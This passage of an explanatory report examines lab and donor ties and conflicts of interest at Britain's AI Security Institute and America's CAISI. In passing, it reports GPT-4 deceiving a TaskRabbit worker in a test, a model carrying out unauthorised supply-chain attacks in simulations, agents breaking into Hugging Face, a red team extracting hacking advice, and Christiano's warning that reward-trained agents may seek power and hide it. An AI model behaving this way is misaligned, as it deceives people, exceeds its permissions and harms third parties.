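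Hogarth gave up a large potential gain by selling. The New York Times put Anthropic's value at about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and reported in May 2026 that it could soon be worth $900 billion. At that valuation, shares worth £100,000 in early 2023 would be worth up to £22.5 million, ignoring dilution from new shares. Neither the newspaper nor the register gives the size of Hogarth's holding.

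He remained a partner at Plural, a venture capital fund. According to the register, he recuses himself from Plural's decisions about companies directly within the institute's scope. Outsiders cannot easily check whether he does so or whether he keeps his promise about confidential information.

The House of Lords committee questioned Hogarth in public and the department's top civil servant in private. It found "no suggestion of a link" between his investments, his appointment and the later policy changes. The timing supports this, at least for the summit, which Sunak announced before the government named Hogarth as chair. Hogarth's article may have helped to change minds earlier, but it called for a slowdown that would probably have reduced the value of his shares. Conjecture, one of the companies he had backed, employed Andrea Miotti, who told Politico that the closeness of effective altruists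 to the labs was a "real regulatory capture story".

The peers were less satisfied with what the public had been able to learn. The department had set no deadline for confirming that the sales were complete and, in the peers' view, had said too little about the other arrangements. The peers recommended a public statement within six months of any such appointment. The register now contains much of the detail they wanted.

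### Matt Clifford, from Entrepreneur First to Anthropic

Clifford was vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board and one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit. He had co-founded Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people start technology businesses, and was on leave from it. Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two founders of DeepMind, had invested in Entrepreneur First in 2017 and again in a £130 million funding round in 2022.

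The investment was in Clifford's company, so a rise in DeepMind's value would not by itself have made him richer. He could still have been reluctant to upset investors whom the company might need again, which is enough for an apparent conflict of interest. The Citizens did not identify any decision he made in DeepMind's favour. It also linked him to Dominic Cummings, but that link is not evidence of ties to AI companies. Cummings, a former Downing Street adviser, conceived the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder that Clifford chaired.

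The best evidence on effective altruism came from Clifford himself. At an effective altruism conference in London in June 2023, he encouraged people who cared about AI safety to join the government or go there on secondment. He warned that talk of apocalypse did not usually persuade policymakers. The government told Politico that he was "not part of the core Effective Altruism movement", though he could recruit from the movement without belonging to its core.

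Clifford's interests came into question again in September 2026, when he joined Anthropic to manage its relations with governments outside North America. He intended to keep chairing ARIA, which holds a commercial licence for Anthropic's technology. According to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* (2026), the business department had reviewed and accepted the arrangement, on condition that he withdrew from any ARIA business where a conflict could arise. Anthropic said he had no part in its commercial discussions with ARIA and had no access to them.

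Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, was not persuaded. In the committee's letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called it a "clear conflict of interest" and asked how the government would stop commercially valuable information about ARIA's research from reaching Anthropic, even by accident. Clifford could stay out of a meeting about a licence, but as chair he would still learn which research the agency planned to fund. On 7 September, three days after the letter, he announced that he would leave ARIA. He is staying until 6 November at the government's request.

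The Next Web reports that nobody has accused Clifford of anything improper. His job at Anthropic doesn't show that he favoured the company in 2023, three years before he joined. But critics of the Taskforce can now point to an adviser who helped to build it and later represented a lab that it tests. Sunak has also taken a post at Anthropic.

### Whether other people could have done the work

The practical defence of the Taskforce is that in 2023 few people outside the labs and groups linked to effective altruism knew how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. ARC Evals had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before their release. A government that excluded everyone with ties to the labs or to effective altruist donors would have had to train its own testers or rely on the companies' results, and the summit was less than five months away when Hogarth took over.

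The strength of this defence depends on what the government wanted to test. To find out whether a model can help someone make a virus, it needed people who knew the models well. If it had wanted to know how AI errors affect benefit claimants, it could have drawn on lawyers, statisticians and campaigners with no connection to either network. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute told Politico that the Taskforce should have centred on affected communities and civil society. She also argued that the word "frontier" was a way of making Big Tech's presence seem necessary, because only those companies build frontier models. Her point has some merit, but cyberattacks and biological weapons were reasonable things for a government to worry about, whoever first suggested them.

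The Taskforce recruited more widely than its critics implied. It brought in the Collective Intelligence Project's founders to design tests of social effects, and Trail of Bits, an ordinary security company. But specialists who mostly come from a few places may share the same mistakes. The House of Lords committee called the risk of regulatory capture "real and growing", and listed "groupthink" and reliance on a narrow pool of private expertise among its causes. It wanted the department to have outsiders systematically challenge its policy work and to measure how new rules affected competition.

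The minister who appeared before the committee did not suggest that the department would do more. In May 2024 the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, wrote that the government had still not acted to guard against capture in key public bodies, Computer Weekly reported. Some of the committee's witnesses also had interests, including Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that warned the peers against a "government-protected cartel" of large AI companies and invests in those companies' rivals.

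### From safety to security

In February 2025 the Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute gained a criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office, and the government said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Hogarth, still its chair, said "the Institute's focus from the start has been on security".

Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic to help transform public services*, disputed Hogarth's account, pointing out that Sunak had also asked the institute to study social harms and that it had invited grant applications on them. The 2023 progress report supports each of them in part. Its examples of frontier risk were cyberattacks and biological threats, and the board included three security officials, but the report also contained a commitment to test AI's effects on society. Hogarth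 was right that security was the main emphasis, but wrong if he meant that the institute had never had any other.

People who had called the institute a distraction from present harms could take the new name as confirmation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, said the government seemed to be signalling that bias and discrimination were no longer a priority. Meyer also thought the institute had stopped looking at loss of control over AI, but the concern about dangerous AI changed less than the political vocabulary did. The AI Security Institute now lists research on whether AI systems behave as intended, whether people can control them when they do not, and whether they could copy themselves or evade oversight. In February 2026 it announced 60 grants for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as intended.

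On the day of the renaming, the government also announced that it would work with Anthropic on using AI in public services and would seek similar arrangements with other labs. This gave industry critics a different reason for suspicion. A government that hopes to use a company's products may be reluctant to publish bad news about them, so the institute could now face pressure to play down risks.

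### Published tests and continuing doubts

By 2026 the institute had over 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year, and other governments, including Australia's and Japan's, had set up similar bodies. When Anthropic held back its Mythos model that April, the institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access for safety testing. It published its findings six days after the announcement, so officials who wanted to warn about Mythos no longer had to rely on Anthropic's own claims. Security experts cited the findings widely.

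Such results only partly answer the charge of marketing. If the institute reports that a model can carry out a difficult cyberattack, the lab may welcome the publicity. Reports that a lab's protections failed are much less useful to it. The institute's red team, which attacks models to find weaknesses, needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The New York Times. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute published a test of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had. An organisation working for OpenAI would probably have little reason to publish that finding.

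Test results are a weaker answer to suspicion of the donors because the institute, like RAND, could produce sound findings without having chosen the right questions. Nobody appears to have measured whether public trust in the institute has risen, but most criticism in 2025 and 2026 was about its narrower remit and limited powers rather than its staff's links to effective altruism.

Some of the institute's staff still come from AI labs. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, previously led the governance team at OpenAI and also advises the prime minister. Salaries below the most senior level reach £145,000, and many employees turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work at the institute. They are therefore unlikely to have joined for the money, though some may return to the industry later.

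Geoffrey Irving, the departing chief scientist, came from DeepMind. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he recalls believing when he left the company that most of the safety research he cared about was best done inside AI developers. He now calls this "a bad take" and says he had his "AI lab blinders on". He thinks such blinders and some groupthink keep the companies' safety teams to a narrow range of methods. This is close to what James Kwak meant by cultural capture, although working in government seems to have weakened it in Irving's case.

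Irving also says that within days of his arrival in 2024, officials asked him to help word the Seoul commitments, safety promises that AI companies, including his former employer DeepMind, made that May. He says his task was to get the technical details right, and nothing suggests that he softened the text for DeepMind. But this is a documented case of a former lab employee helping to write a policy that applied to his old company, and neither Politico nor The Citizens had found such a case in 2023.

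The institute also depends on the companies' goodwill. It has no regulatory power, and it shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers receive no information about how the leading models are trained, while the institute says it has "privileged access" to developers' approaches. A lab that disliked a report could offer less access next time, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the institute had softened its findings to keep its access. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Onwurah asked the government whether the labs' voluntary commitments were still enough or whether it was considering new legal requirements.

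## Two contested appointments at the US AI Safety Institute

The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same month Britain's Taskforce became an institute. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency whose scientists work on measurement and technical standards. Like its British counterpart, it needed people who could test frontier models, and most of them had ties to the labs or to effective altruist donors.

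Two appointments at the US AI Safety Institute caused disputes. In March 2024 critics objected to appointing Paul Christiano because of his beliefs about AI. The Trump administration later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In April 2026 Collin Burns lost the top job there within days, reportedly because he had worked for Anthropic.

### Christiano's work and his ties

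Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. His best-known safety research there was foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. The method can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also benefited OpenAI's business by helping to turn language models into chatbots that people would pay for.

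He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and started the testing team that became METR. That team ran the GPT-4 test in which the model lied to a TaskRabbit worker about its eyesight. He was also one of the advisers to Britain's Taskforce whom The Citizens had examined.

Christiano had already spent four years working on alignment at OpenAI before his organisation received grants from Open Philanthropy and other effective altruist donors, so those grants can't have caused his concern about AI. Open Philanthropy also funded OpenAI in those years, so a determined critic could argue that its influence began earlier. But it is at least as likely that the donors funded him because they already agreed with him.

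### The reported revolt at NIST

In March 2024, before the Commerce Department announced Christiano's appointment, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists were threatening to resign over it. They reportedly feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism could compromise the institute's objectivity and integrity. According to the report, the choice came directly from Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, and one source said the department had rushed Christiano through the hiring process without anyone knowing.

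The complaint about hiring would have been reasonable whatever Christiano believed, because the post was not political and career scientists may well object when a cabinet secretary picks a colleague for them. The complaint about effective altruism needed more support than VentureBeat gave it. VentureBeat said that Christiano was known for his ties to the movement but did not describe them. It also said that "many say" the movement had become "cult-like", without naming anyone who did.

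The evidence for a revolt is thin. VentureBeat relied on at least two anonymous sources "with direct knowledge of the situation" and did not say where they worked. Some readers doubted that the sources were NIST employees, since a reporter would normally mention a fact that strengthened the story. Others answered that employees afraid of being identified might have asked the reporter to leave it out. The article did not say how many of the agency's thousands of employees had threatened to resign. VentureBeat contacted Raimondo, Christiano and the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, but the article contains no reply from any of them.

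Some NIST scientists were probably unhappy. Three months earlier, House Science Committee leaders from both parties had told the agency that AI safety research was often self-referential, and NIST staff could easily have thought the same. But the article doesn't show that the discontent was widespread.

### What Christiano's defender said

The article also quoted Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, who defended Christiano. Kaushik called him "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from AI that Biden's executive order had asked NIST to do. On X he wrote that a quick hire should be celebrated, because the order's deadlines required speed. The Federation has received grants from Horizon, but Kaushik also said that he understood the scientists' apprehension, and that he hoped Raimondo would reconsider the appointment if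 it made NIST's "superstar scientists" quit.

The claim about Christiano's qualifications is only half right. Testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon requires drawing out everything the model can do, and Christiano had as much experience of that as almost anyone. It also requires a biologist to judge whether the model's instructions would work in a laboratory. Christiano's degrees are in mathematics and computer science, so he could lead such tests only if the institute also hired or borrowed biologists.

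Kaushik's appeal to the executive order also has a weakness. Christiano's own priorities mattered less if Biden had already ordered NIST to study catastrophic risks. But RAND, which Open Philanthropy also funded, had reportedly supplied drafts for parts of that order, so Kaushik's argument will not reassure someone who distrusts the donor's influence on it.

Kaushik came closest to the scientists' likely concern when he said that NIST had always done "methodical measurement research that is highly grounded" and was now trying to test for "hypothetical risks". A laboratory can check scales against a standard weight, but there is no comparable reference for checking a test of whether an AI could cause a catastrophe, so much depends on the judgement of the people who run the test. They decide how much help to give the model, how many attempts it gets and what counts as success.

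People with different beliefs about AI could describe the GPT-4 test differently, and both descriptions would fit the transcript. Someone who expects AI to escape human control might say that the model hired a human and deceived him, while a sceptic might say that it told one lie with a lot of help from the researchers. Christiano's beliefs could have influenced how he designed or interpreted such tests, but a sceptic's could have too, for instance by leading the sceptic to stop a test too early. Any tester the institute chose would have had some opinion about AI, but it could let people with different opinions check the work by publishing how it ran each test and what the model did.

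### Christiano in government

Raimondo went ahead and appointed Christiano Head of AI Safety in April 2024. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, he would design and run tests of frontier models, mainly for abilities that could threaten national security. The announcement listed his work at OpenAI but did not mention effective altruism or say whether he would stay out of tests of OpenAI's models.

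Christiano was one of seven leaders. The others included Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist who was to work with civil society groups, and Adam Russell, an anthropologist who had managed research programmes for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Most of them had no obvious link to the donors. But Christiano was in charge of the tests, and the unhappy scientists reportedly distrusted his judgement.

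According to Insurance Journal (2025), the institute under Kelly reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. She left in February 2025, soon after President Trump took office. That June, the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into CAISI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* described the new centre in its title as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science".

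In July 2026 Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* still listed Christiano as head of AI safety and counted him among the strongest technical talent in Washington. The praise comes from a publication whose main funder, as the article discloses, is Coefficient Giving, which also backed Christiano's old organisation. Christiano had by then worked for the Trump administration for at least 18 months, even though his ties to effective altruism had reportedly caused a revolt and David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had denounced groups tied to the movement. His managers may have found him too useful to lose, or his non-political post may have protected him.

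### Christiano's return to OpenAI

In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the non-profit that controls OpenAI, and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across the company. He also became a non-voting observer on the board of the commercial company. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described his government role in the past tense, but the OpenAI Foundation's announcement listed him as a current senior technical adviser at CAISI. The Foundation added in a footnote that in that role he would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from "all model evaluations".

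This is a clearer conflict of interest than anything in VentureBeat's article. In 2026 he held positions at both a company and the government body that tests its models, whereas by 2024 he had been gone from OpenAI for three years and nobody showed that he owed it anything. The promised recusal is broad enough to deal with most of the problem, since it also covers tests of OpenAI's rivals. But it keeps him from the work Raimondo hired him to do, so the government loses much of the benefit of his expertise.

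In his first public statement after joining the board, he wrote that rapid progress in AI carried a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", and that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level (Raj, 2026, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*). He expected people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they built it without better alignment, and warned that "most people could die" (Mint, *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns*).

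He also gave reasons that others can examine. His main concern was that AI systems could be doing all the research needed to build better AI systems within several months to several years. After that, he thought, six months might bring more progress in algorithms than the almost ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared. He called the evidence uncertain, because each further improvement might be harder to find and researchers might run short of computing power. He also argued that training AI agents to maximise rewards could lead them to seek power and hide what they were doing, and that recent incidents had made this more than a theoretical concern.

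There is little sign that joining OpenAI's board changed what he said. He had worked on the same danger for most of a decade, and he said in the same statement that the company was failing to deal with it. He asked the public to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". People who regard warnings as advertising will still notice that a new board member was describing how powerful OpenAI's technology might become. Whether he is right depends mostly on how far AI can automate its own development.

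### Collin Burns's few days at CAISI

By the time CAISI needed a new director in 2026, the Trump administration was in open conflict with Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. On 27 February the administration ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, according to the Associated Press' *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026). Defence secretary Pete Hegseth also declared the company a supply chain risk, which could prevent military suppliers from doing business with it.

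In April the Commerce Department nevertheless chose Burns, who had worked as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to lead CAISI. Accounts of how he lost the job differ. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Mitchell (2026) reported for the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that the department picked somebody else while Burns was still onboarding. A Commerce official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. According to a summary by MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, the Washington Post reported that Burns had been asked to resign as director and that the White House removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic.

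The two accounts can be reconciled. Transformer puts the removal four days into Burns's tenure, so he could have been both the director and a new employee still being onboarded. Mitchell's article first said that Burns would leave CAISI and later withdrew that wording, which suggests that even people close to the matter were unsure whether he had fully joined.

The more important disagreement is about who made the decision and why. Mitchell attributes it to the Commerce Department and cites one of its officials, who had a reason to present the change as the department's own. The Post and Transformer attribute it to the White House. Their version explains more, because the department presumably knew where its candidate had last worked when it chose him, and it is hard to see what changed within a week unless somebody outside the department objected.

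The reason for Burns's removal is less certain than the removal itself. The Commerce statement quoted by Mitchell praised Burns's successor and gave no reason for dropping Burns. Transformer says only that people attributed the move "in part" to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. That explanation is likely, given the public and bitter dispute with the company, but it comes from people describing someone else's reasons.

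### Was there a good reason to remove him?

A defender of the White House could reasonably argue that a director who had just left Anthropic might have gone easy on former colleagues, or might have known things about the company's plans that he could not properly use. CAISI tests Anthropic's models, and that April the government was deciding how to respond to Mythos, which Anthropic had called too dangerous for general release. If the director had recused himself from everything to do with Anthropic, he would have missed CAISI's most important work that spring.

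The reports describe hostility to Anthropic. They do not suggest that the White House feared Burns would favour the company, which would be the usual objection to the revolving door. A concern about favouritism would also have applied to OpenAI, where Burns had worked too and whose models CAISI also tests. None of the accounts mentions OpenAI as a problem, and Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher, kept his job.

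Parts of the government were still working with Anthropic. Mitchell notes a report that the National Security Agency was using Mythos. In early May, a spokesperson told Axios that CAISI's partnership with Anthropic was continuing under renegotiated terms (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

The White House could have had a better reason to object if Burns still owned Anthropic shares, because his decisions could then have affected his own wealth. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has said that Burns gave up Anthropic equity to serve. Neither Mitchell nor Transformer mentions any shares. If Ball is right, Burns had already given up money to remove the financial conflict, and he lost the job because of his work history, which he couldn't change.

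### Objecting to beliefs and objecting to an employer

Christiano's critics objected to his beliefs, although he had also worked for a lab. The reported objection to Burns concerned his former employer. The reports about his removal do not mention effective altruism or quote him on AGI.

A scientist's employer is easy to verify, and governments have long-established ways of handling the resulting conflicts of interest, such as having the scientist sell shares or stay out of certain decisions. Beliefs are harder to verify, and there is no disclosure form for them. A government can't ask a scientist to give up the view that AI is dangerous, and a rule against hiring anyone who holds it would exclude many of the people who know how to test for the danger. The rule would also prejudge whether AI is dangerous, which the tests are supposed to determine.

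The objection to Christiano, at least as Kaushik explained it, was nevertheless more relevant to the institute's work than the objection to Burns. If a tester's beliefs affect his results, the public gets bad information about AI. The scientists had grounds to ask how the institute would prevent this, even if they went too far in treating membership of a movement as evidence of bias. Removing Burns because the president was quarrelling with his old company would not improve the tests. It could make the results less credible, because other companies might conclude that the head of CAISI needs to be on good terms with the White House.

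### Chris Fall's three months

Chris Fall, who had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced Burns. In April a Commerce spokesman praised his "scientific leadership" and called him the next director, without suggesting that the appointment was temporary. Fall had no reported ties to an AI lab or to effective altruism, so neither side had much reason to suspect him.

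Fall had none of the suspected ties, but he doesn't seem to have had much influence. Before the government restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models that summer, he reportedly received a briefing on what the technology could do, and his office seems to have tested it a few days earlier. Transformer judged that the tests had made little difference to the decision. It described Sacks, the White House chief of staff, the treasury secretary and several business leaders as competing to influence the president.

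On 20 July the Commerce Department confirmed that Fall was resigning three months after taking the job, Axios' *Scoop* reported. An official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean at Purdue University who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks.

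In an August letter to Lutnick, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, described Fall's departure in two different ways. The letter, issued by Democrats on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, first says that Fall "resigned", then says that public reporting indicates that the White House "abruptly ousted" both Burns and Fall (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). One article it cites for the second description, a Wall Street Journal story of 9 June, was published six weeks before Fall left. Fall may have left under pressure, as officials who resign after three months sometimes do, but the letter offers no good evidence of it. It is therefore safer to say that Fall resigned, though "removed" fits most accounts of Burns's departure.

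### The missing page and the halted reports

CAISI also became less open in the months after Burns's removal. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let CAISI test new models before their release. Developers often supply versions with some or all safeguards removed so that testers can see what a model can do, and some testing could take place in classified settings (NIST, 2026). By 11 May the department's page about the agreements had disappeared. Rozen, reporting for Reuters, found an error message at the address, which later redirected to CAISI's website.

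The department did not explain why it removed the page, according to Transformer. Two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer in July that the center was still testing frontier models as before.

More seriously, The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out Trump's new executive order on AI. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, described a fight inside the White House over who should review powerful models and how much the public should see.

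The order, signed on 2 June, gives this explanation some support. It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. It also let the head of the National Security Agency decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, pointed to these provisions in a letter to two White House officials on 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He supported the security aims but asked the officials to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that researchers and companies had used its findings, for example to avoid Chinese models with serious security flaws.

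The reporting suggests that the administration paused the reports because of secrecy about cyber weapons and rivalry between agencies, and these reasons are enough to explain the pause. None of this shows that the administration acted because it thought a lab or a donor had captured CAISI's staff. Christiano was still at CAISI at the time, but neither Gizmodo nor Budd connects him with the pause.

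The pause was also incomplete. NIST put on its website a July assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, which Khanna cites in his letter. The two bodies found that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Khanna complained more narrowly that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing findings on Chinese models' propaganda and censorship, although the administration had told it to study them in its own AI plan. He asked Lutnick to explain, by 1 September, the removals of Burns and Fall, the missing page and the blocked reports.

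Whatever the reason, the pause made it harder to answer the suspicion that officials who warn about AI are repeating what the labs told them. Britain's institute had published its tests of Mythos, but an American official who relies on unpublished tests, whether to warn or to reassure, has to ask the public for trust. The best protection against a tester's personal beliefs is to let people who disagree with him inspect his results, and they can't do that when the results stay inside the government.

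### Closer to the White House

In the autumn the administration renamed CAISI again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 12 October the news site The Information reported that three of its senior officials would move to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The three, whom it did not name, would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Budd had written to both men in June.

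A senior Commerce official told The Information that six months earlier Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre. That would have been around April, when Burns lost his job. The timing fits reports that the White House was behind his removal, but the invitation may have been unrelated. A White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI.

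By November critics had begun to worry about a different kind of capture. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), two former officials said CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that the administration might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. This is what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which influence weakens oversight. The article does not identify a finding that anyone changed. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money.

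Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the British institute receives, although Transformer reported that a government loan had raised the total for 2026 to about $15 million. A small budget makes the problem of ties to labs and donors worse, because an agency that can't afford to train its own testers has to hire people whom a lab or a donor has trained. A House bill would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million and write its duties into law, which would make the agency harder for any administration to sideline.

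The institute also still needed a director. The Commerce Department had promised an appointment within weeks, but almost four months later, on 8 November, the head of NIST was still running both NIST and the institute.

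## Officials who warned about AGI and then worked for AI companies

The New York Times published the columnist Ezra Klein's interview with Ben Buchanan on 4 March 2025, under the headline "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". Buchanan had left office as President Biden's special adviser on AI about six weeks earlier, and by the end of May he was advising Anthropic. Collin Burns had worked for Anthropic before the government hired him, so critics could suspect that the company had shaped his views. News of Buchanan's work for Anthropic came after his warning, so that work could explain what he told Klein only if he had already started it in March or hoped for a job of that kind.

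### What Buchanan told Ezra Klein

Buchanan defined AGI as "a system capable of doing almost any cognitive task a human can do". According to Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, he thought transformative AI would probably arrive before the end of the decade. Klein expected it sooner, within two to three years. He said people from the labs and from government kept telling him it was about to happen, so the beliefs of officials like Buchanan were part of his evidence.

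Buchanan reasoned mainly from trends, arguing that one could "draw the lines on the graph" and conclude that the technology was coming soon, without a detailed plan for 2027 or 2028. He also argued that the United States had to keep its lead in AI for national security, that safety rules had helped the early railways, and that unchecked use of AI could erode people's rights. Someone who only wanted to advertise AI would probably have left out the point about rights.

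In *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus put the chance of AGI within two to three years at almost zero. He wrote that AI systems still could not reliably apply an abstract rule to unfamiliar cases, reason about abstractions, keep facts about individuals straight or understand complex sentences, four problems he had listed in a 2001 book. He also complained that Klein and Buchanan never discussed the poor reception of OpenAI's new model, GPT-4.5, or signs of diminishing returns from building bigger models.

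That omission was a weakness, because a trend continues only if its causes do. But Marcus relied heavily on the models of early 2025, and the labs have since built much more capable ones. He has also long advocated a rival approach to AI, which gives him a stake in the argument. Klein's two to three years are not over, so the dispute is still unresolved.

Marcus thought AI companies, which need to justify their valuations, had "fooled a lot of people in government who aren't technical experts". This is close to Lee Vinsel's original idea of criti-hype, in which the speaker is credulous rather than corrupt. In the Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2025), the technology critic Max Read objected that AGI has no agreed meaning and that talk of its arrival helps the companies raise money. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cited the interview in arguing that the American government had become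 the AI industry's "chief enabler".

Neither Marcus nor Read mentioned a job at Anthropic. Marcus even praised Buchanan for asking for "intellectual humility", though Klein later told him that Buchanan had probably meant humility about policy, not dates. Marcus noticed only one plug for Anthropic, from Klein, who called it "slightly damning" that the Biden administration had not used Claude to write its confidential memos.

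### Biden officials at Anthropic

In *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Semafor, 30 May 2025), Albergotti (2025) reported that Trump officials had complained at a White House meeting about Anthropic hiring former Biden staff. He named two employees and an adviser. The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump* gives more detail about their positions.

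| Former official | Work under Biden | Role at Anthropic | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | White House economic policy, then director of the US AI Safety Institute | Head of Beneficial Deployments | Joined in March 2025 |
| Tarun Chhabra | Coordinator for technology and national security at the National Security Council | Head of National Security | Hired by the end of May 2025 |
| Ben Buchanan | Special adviser on AI | Adviser on safety and other issues | Advising by the end of May 2025 |

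The Daily Beast names a fourth, legislative analyst Benjamin Merkel, and describes him as a former Biden aide. Albergotti lists him among the staff who had worked for Republicans.

Kelly's move raises the most direct conflict-of-interest question. The institute she ran had an agreement to test Anthropic's models before release, and she joined the company about a month after leaving. Nobody has shown that she treated Anthropic gently. But regulators or testers who might later want a job at a company have a reason to stay on good terms with it, whatever their views on AGI.

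Chhabra's work for Anthropic brought him back before Congress in December 2025, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025). He put his Anthropic title at the top of his statement, so senators could judge his advice with his employer in mind.

Buchanan's main job is as an assistant professor at Johns Hopkins University, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Ben Buchanan*. Albergotti does not say when Buchanan began to advise Anthropic or whether the company pays him. Buchanan also had an older, much weaker link to the company through Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where he had directed a project on AI and cybersecurity. The Washington Examiner reported that the center received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. Open Philanthropy's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was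 a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021, at about the time Buchanan entered the White House. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

Buchanan's views on chip exports did not noticeably change after he left office. In government, he was one of the main designers of a rule limiting exports of advanced chips, including to the Gulf states. In 2025, while he was advising Anthropic, he opposed President Trump's deal to send large numbers of chips there, according to Albergotti's source. This counts against the idea that Anthropic changed his mind. It doesn't rule out that Anthropic took him on because he had made policies it liked, or that he had expected it to.

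### Sacks's charge and Jack Clark's reply

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published an essay called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". He described AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*). David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Bloomberg's *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that he also said the company was to blame for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

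Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and differed slightly in others, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The background was a fight over state AI laws. The White House had supported a ten-year ban, which Anthropic opposed as "too blunt". Anthropic then became the only major AI company to back California's SB 53, which requires AI developers to be open about safety and protects whistleblowers. Clark said he would have preferred a federal law, but Congress was slow. He compared the rules he wanted to labels on food and medicine, with thresholds to protect start-ups.

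SB 53 gives Sacks's charge only modest support. Transparency rules cost a large lab little and could cost a challenger with a smaller budget relatively more. But they don't give anyone the power to deny a newcomer permission to build a model, the kind of control over entry that George Stigler had in mind. OpenAI would also gain from a law that shut out rivals, but it said only after SB 53 had passed that it could "live with it".

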